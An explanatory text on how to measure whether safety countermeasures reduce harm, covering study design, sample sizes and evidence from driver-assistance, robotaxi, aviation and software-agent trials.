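Catching planted errors shows that a reviewer can find faults, but not that her work reduces customers' losses. Measuring that effect requires comparing how often harm occurs with and without the countermeasure. A careless comparison of cars with and without a safety device, for example, can make the device look effective when crashes fell because of better headlights or more careful owners.

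### Setting up a fair comparison

A delivery company may want to know whether it can prevent crashes by using a camera that warns drivers when they look away from the road. It should first specify the type of accident that the camera could prevent, such as a van running into the vehicle ahead. If it also counts crashes that the camera can't affect, such as scrapes in a car park, it could miss a real benefit.

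The company also needs vans without the camera for comparison. If drivers volunteer for the camera, the careful ones may be more likely to do so, and their vans would crash less even without it. Comparing this year with last year avoids that problem, but a mild winter could also lower the crash rate. The best method is to choose at random which 1,000 vans get the camera. Researchers who study cars that people have already bought can't do this, so they adjust for the differences they know about, such as drivers' ages.

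Crash counts mean little without exposure, the amount of driving that could have led to a crash. Exposure is usually measured in miles. A mile of motorway carries different risks from a mile of city street, so the company should record motorway and city miles separately if it can.

The study should also record when the camera was working. If the camera halves crashes while it is working, but drivers cover the lens for 60% of their miles, the crash rate falls by only 20%. Comparing miles with the lens covered and uncovered could be misleading, because drivers may cover it on exactly the trips when they plan to use their phones. The main comparison should therefore be between all the vans that got a camera and all those that didn't. The records of camera use can help explain the result.

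The camera could also cause other kinds of crashes. For example, drivers may brake sharply when it warns them and be hit from behind. The company should therefore compare total injuries as well as the kind of crash it wants to prevent.

### How many crashes a study needs

Crash numbers vary by chance, so a small difference between two groups may mean nothing. If both groups drive the same distance, the number of crashes needed in the group without the countermeasure is roughly

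*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)²

Here *r* is the crash rate with the countermeasure divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a countermeasure with no effect would appear to have one in only 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a study would detect an effect of the chosen size four times out of five.

For a 20% reduction, *r* is 0.8, and the formula gives 7.85 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 354 crashes in the group without the countermeasure. The group with it would have about 283.

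We can estimate how long this would take the van company by assuming that each van covers 20,000 miles a year. In four US urban areas, drivers ran into the back of another vehicle about 0.43 times per million miles, not counting motorways (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). At that rate, 1,000 vans would have fewer than nine such crashes a year.

| True reduction | Crashes without the camera | Crashes with it | Time needed |
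|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,492 | 1,343 | About 170 years |
| 20% | 354 | 283 | About 41 years |
| 50% | 48 | 24 | About 6 years |

The company can't detect a 20% reduction by itself in any useful time. It could pool its records with other fleets or use weaker evidence, such as how long drivers look away from the road. The figures in the table are minimums because the formula assumes that crashes occur independently at a steady rate. Real rates change with the weather and the driver.

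A study with too few crashes will often find no significant difference even when the countermeasure works, so a nonsignificant result from such a study doesn't show whether the countermeasure works.

### What zero accidents can show

Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. That is too few miles to show that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. People driving in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, the robotaxis would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with about a one-in-three chance of having none (e^−1.1 = 0.33).

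By the rule of three, used earlier for the F-16's test flights, the fatal crash rate could still be as high as 3 per 50 million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring this upper limit down to the human rate.

Having no crashes is much stronger evidence that a countermeasure works when the usual number is high. If the 1,000 vans with cameras went a year without hitting anyone, when nearly nine such crashes were normal, luck alone would be very unlikely to produce that result.

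### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. It is fairly easy to evaluate because most drivers leave it on and it mainly targets one kind of crash.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with different features. On motorway-type roads, those with emergency braking and its collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often per mile than those without them (95% confidence interval 29% to 64%). Earlier US studies that combined data from several carmakers found reductions of 49% to 50% on all roads.

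This is among the best evidence for any countermeasure discussed so far, because studies of different cars found large, closely matching effects. The system also doesn't depend on getting a distracted driver to respond. However, Cicchino cites research showing that it works less well at high speeds and with motorcycles and trucks, and it did not brake in either of the fatal BlueCruise crashes.

### Why Nissan's partial automation got no credit

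Some of the Rogues also had ProPILOT Assist, a partial driving automation system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. It would add a safety benefit only if it prevented crashes that emergency braking and lane departure prevention (a brief steering correction when the car drifts) don't already prevent.

Cicchino used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and carmakers' records of which features each car had. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and drivers' age and sex. She counted rear-end crashes in which the Rogue hit the other car, and lane departures in which the driver wasn't deliberately changing lanes.

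The initial results for ProPILOT Assist looked good. Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use such systems. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist's lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle.

| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist compared with | Motorway-type roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone (rear-end crashes) | 26% lower | 43% lower |
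| Lane departure prevention alone (lane departures) | 25% lower | 31% lower |

ProPILOT Assist is very unlikely to have prevented more crashes where people seldom used it, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. The motorway results were also only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050 and 0.053).

Better headlights may explain part of the reduction in lane departures on motorways, which was larger in the dark, at 43%, than in daylight. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones (IIHS, 2024). But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain the whole reduction. They should matter even less in rear-end crashes, where the other car has tail lights. Another possible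 explanation is that people who pay extra for automation drive differently.

The check on slow roads is also limited, because Cicchino knew how far the cars went in total but not on which roads. If ordinary Rogues did 30% of their miles on slow roads and those with ProPILOT Assist did 20%, the second group would have a third fewer slow-road crashes per total mile even if both groups drove equally safely. If the owners of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways instead, the study would have underestimated any benefit there. So the check is a good reason not to credit the system, but it doesn't prove that the system had no effect.

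The rate of lane departures was 11% lower for BMWs with partial automation than for those with lane departure prevention alone, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 17% higher. Cicchino didn't analyse BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, also had a better emergency braking system. An earlier insurance study had found that property damage claims fell by 25% in BMWs with both emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, compared with 13% in those with emergency braking but no adaptive cruise control. Someone who didn't know about the better braking system could easily have attributed the larger drop to the cruise control.

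### How much partial automation could prevent

Nobody knew whether the automation was on in any of these crashes. Cicchino cites a study of GM's Super Cruise in which drivers never used the system in 28% of the cars that had it. In the other cars, it was on for an average of 40% of the miles driven on roads where it worked. At 40% use, even a system that halved crashes while it was on would reduce the overall rate on those roads by only 20%. A study would need several hundred crashes to detect that reduction, but Cicchino had 73 rear-end crashes on motorways by Rogues with ProPILOT Assist.

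The possible gain for overall road safety is also small. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported US crashes were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used the automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. That seems right for these cars, but they are early designs, and newer systems may do better or worse.

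Officials at IIHS, where Cicchino works, have since described the evidence differently. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quotes Jessica Jermakian, who leads the institute's vehicle research, as saying of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." David Harkey, the institute's president, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats in 2024, but later told WTOP (2026) that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he worried they might encourage distraction.

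Harkey may have been talking about what the systems could achieve, while Jermakian was describing what the data show. WTOP's article mentions no new study that would explain a change of view. Until one appears, Jermakian's statement is the better guide for deciding whether to count partial automation as a countermeasure.

### Mazda's bundles

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Claims are far more numerous and include minor crashes. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers 11.3 million vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for a year). Mazda sold most of the features in bundles, and each bundle in the table includes everything in the one above it.

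| Bundle | What it adds | Claims for damage to the insured car | Claims for damage to others' property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency braking, collision warning | −3% | −13% |
| B | Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | −4% | −16% |
| C | Lane departure prevention | −5% | −19% |
| D | Braking for pedestrians | −16% | −30% |
| E | Driver Attention Alert | −13% | −23% |
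| F | Emergency braking in reverse | −17% | −39% |

All these reductions are statistically significant. Mazda was improving its emergency braking as it added features, so the difference between one row of the table and the next may reflect better braking as well as the added feature. Subtracting rows would credit pedestrian braking with a further 11-percentage-point reduction in property damage claims, but those claims mostly come from hitting other cars. The improved emergency braking probably accounts for much of that reduction. The two effects can't be separated in this data, because almost every car with the newer braking also had the rest of the bundle.

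For damage to the insured car, the confidence intervals for bundles D and E overlap almost completely (7% to 25% lower and 2% to 23% lower), although subtracting one estimate from the other would also suggest that Driver Attention Alert made things worse. HLDI had few recent Mazdas without these features for comparison.

HLDI's results are also weak evidence against driver monitoring in general, because Driver Attention Alert is a different device from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. It estimates fatigue from the car's forward-facing camera and other vehicle data, and it starts working only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph. Still, the results don't support Mazda (2026), which lists driver monitoring among the technologies that are helping to reduce claims.

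The large improvement with bundle F also needs careful interpretation. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) explains that automatic braking in reverse prevents many low-speed knocks in car parks, which make up the bulk of insurance claims. Preventing them saves a lot of money but probably few lives. Claims for injuries to other people fell significantly with bundles A, B and C, by 9%, 18% and 21% respectively. They also fell by 21% with bundle F, but that reduction could have been due to chance.

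HLDI also checked whether the kind of harm changed. With the three older bundles, owners made fewer low-cost claims for damage to their own cars but more high-cost claims. HLDI's explanation is that early systems did little about high-speed crashes and that damaged cars with sensors cost more to repair, though the shift could also mean that crashes became worse.

Cars with a head-up display, which projects the speed and warnings onto the windscreen, had 3% to 9% fewer claims, depending on the type. This is rare evidence from real roads that a display's position may affect safety. But people who pay for a head-up display may differ from those who don't, and HLDI can't tell which crashes the display might have prevented.

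Traffic Sign Recognition, by contrast, was associated with 6% more property damage claims. The increase was statistically significant, but HLDI estimated the effects of ten bundles and features on five kinds of claim, and two or three of those 50 estimates would probably reach significance by chance.

### Aircraft warnings and changes at the same time

Aviation regulators usually require a safety device on every airliner, so after a few years no airliners without the device are left for comparison. Researchers then have to compare accidents before and after the device was introduced.

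In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. Crashes of this kind became much rarer among US airlines. But in the same decade the FAA gave air traffic controllers software that alerted them when an aircraft on their radar was too low. Both measures target the same kind of accident, so a simple before-and-after count can't show how much each one contributed.

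The United States required TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, on larger airliners by the end of 1993. Its effect is also hard to measure, because collisions between airliners and other aircraft were already rare. If a country averaged one every eight years, it would have a 37% chance of going the next eight years without one even if nothing had changed. It would take about 24 years without a collision to make luck an unlikely explanation, and by then radar, procedures and traffic would have changed too.

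The result also depends on which accidents researchers count. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. TCAS doesn't order pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground. Researchers could reasonably exclude this collision when studying whether those orders work, but not when studying whether passengers are safe from collisions.

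### Is removing the driver safer than supervising?

Partial automation leaves a person with the dull job of watching. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver in the car whose attention could lapse. Teoh and colleagues compared the robotaxis' crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They left out motorways, which the driverless Waymos didn't use.

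| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Causing injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle ran into the Waymo | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

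The overall reduction is far too large to be luck, but the result for cyclists is compatible with either a large benefit or a serious problem.

The main difficulty was making the counts comparable. Waymo had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For Waymo's driverless cars, they excluded 308 of 372 incidents. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, above the human rate of 4.1.

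The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, but they would have to have misjudged many incidents to reverse it. Across all the companies in the data, the reports recorded police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers classed as not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If those shares also held for Waymo's driverless cars, police would have been involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents, which would still put Waymo's rate 59% below the human one.

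The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's safety because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so they had no one inside to injure. Empty cars also add traffic. If robotaxis put many more vehicles on the road, total injuries could rise even while the rate per mile falls.

The roads also differed. Waymo drove in only part of each urban area, and nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes by human drivers. Nobody can work out how much this affects the comparison without mileage for each type of road. The human figures also include drunk drivers and older cars without emergency braking, so they are easier to beat than figures for sober drivers in new cars would be.

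Finding out whether removing the driver is safer than having one supervise would require comparing the same cars on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Even a perfect comparison with ordinary drivers wouldn't answer that question. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes happened with supervision, but it publishes mileage only for the driverless cars, so the crash rate under supervision can't be calculated. Studies of partial automation can't supply that rate, because they tested for a benefit mainly on motorways.

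Waymo still has remote staff who assist its cars, but it limits where the cars may go and uses a driving system that doesn't need someone ready to take the wheel. That fits Bainbridge's advice to provide a reliable automatic response when a person can't act in time. Waymo's success doesn't show that other companies can build one, however. Cruise also ran driverless cars, and it stopped in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation during the study period, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate without its mileage.

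In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Harkey says these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the current data are too poor for monitoring a large expansion. Both claims seem fair.

### The crashes that nobody records properly

Driverless cars at least belong to companies that usually know when one has crashed. With partial automation, the carmaker may not find out.

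After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that the data Ford's cars sent to the company did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. Carmakers also differed in how many crashes they reported to the regulator and how they learned of them. A company whose cars automatically report every crash could look more dangerous than one that learns of crashes only from lawsuits or the news. Without a federal requirement to record what the automation was doing, police, investigators and carmakers may lack the information they need.

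NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA, the car safety regulator, require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes. It also recommended requiring the cars' event recorders to store whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it had blocked an attempt to turn it on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

These records would help investigators explain individual crashes and let researchers count crashes that happened with the automation on. Researchers still couldn't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles were driven with it on. NTSB earlier asked NHTSA to make carmakers report those miles. It has now closed that recommendation as superseded, after what it considered unacceptable action by NHTSA, and its new recommendations to NHTSA don't mention mileage. The omission is unfortunate because many cars already transmit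 data that could include it.

Teoh and colleagues want companies that run driverless cars to report mileage by month and location, and to say whether a person was supervising. Applying the same rule to partial automation would let researchers compare similar cars on the same roads with the system on and off. The researchers would still have to account for drivers who switch it on only when the road is easy.

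### Trials in factories, streets and software

The same procedure works for the other countermeasures, though some are much easier to test than others.

Serious injuries from industrial robots are rare at any one site. If one robot in 100 injured someone each year, a trial of a new safety scanner would need 35,400 robot-years in each group to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. No single factory could run such a trial, but an insurer or regulator might combine records from thousands of sites. The count should include injuries to maintenance staff as well as operators, because people may disable a scanner that often stops the line, and whoever has to work inside the fence may then be injured.

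External signals on vehicles are hard to test because a message on one car can lead pedestrians to misjudge another, as it did in the virtual-road experiment. If a company switched on the displays in a random half of its cars, a misleading message could cause a collision with a car in the other half, and the company would count that collision against the cars with their displays off. It would be better to switch the displays on in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, leave them off in the others, and count every collision between a vehicle and a pedestrian in both groups, whoever owned the vehicle.

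Software agents are the easiest to study because a company can assign safeguards at random and log every session, including whether a safeguard was on and who bypassed it. Suppose that one session in 1,000 destroys someone's work, and that 2,000 developers each run five sessions a day. If half of them used a new approval prompt, each group would reach 354,000 sessions in about 71 working days. That would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in these losses, unless a few careless people account for most of them.

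The company should count developers who bypass the new prompt as part of the group that received it. If it drops them, an irritating prompt could look safe because only careful people put up with it. The logs won't show silent defects in the agents' code. To count those, someone has to take the faults that customers report weeks later and trace each one to the session that caused it.
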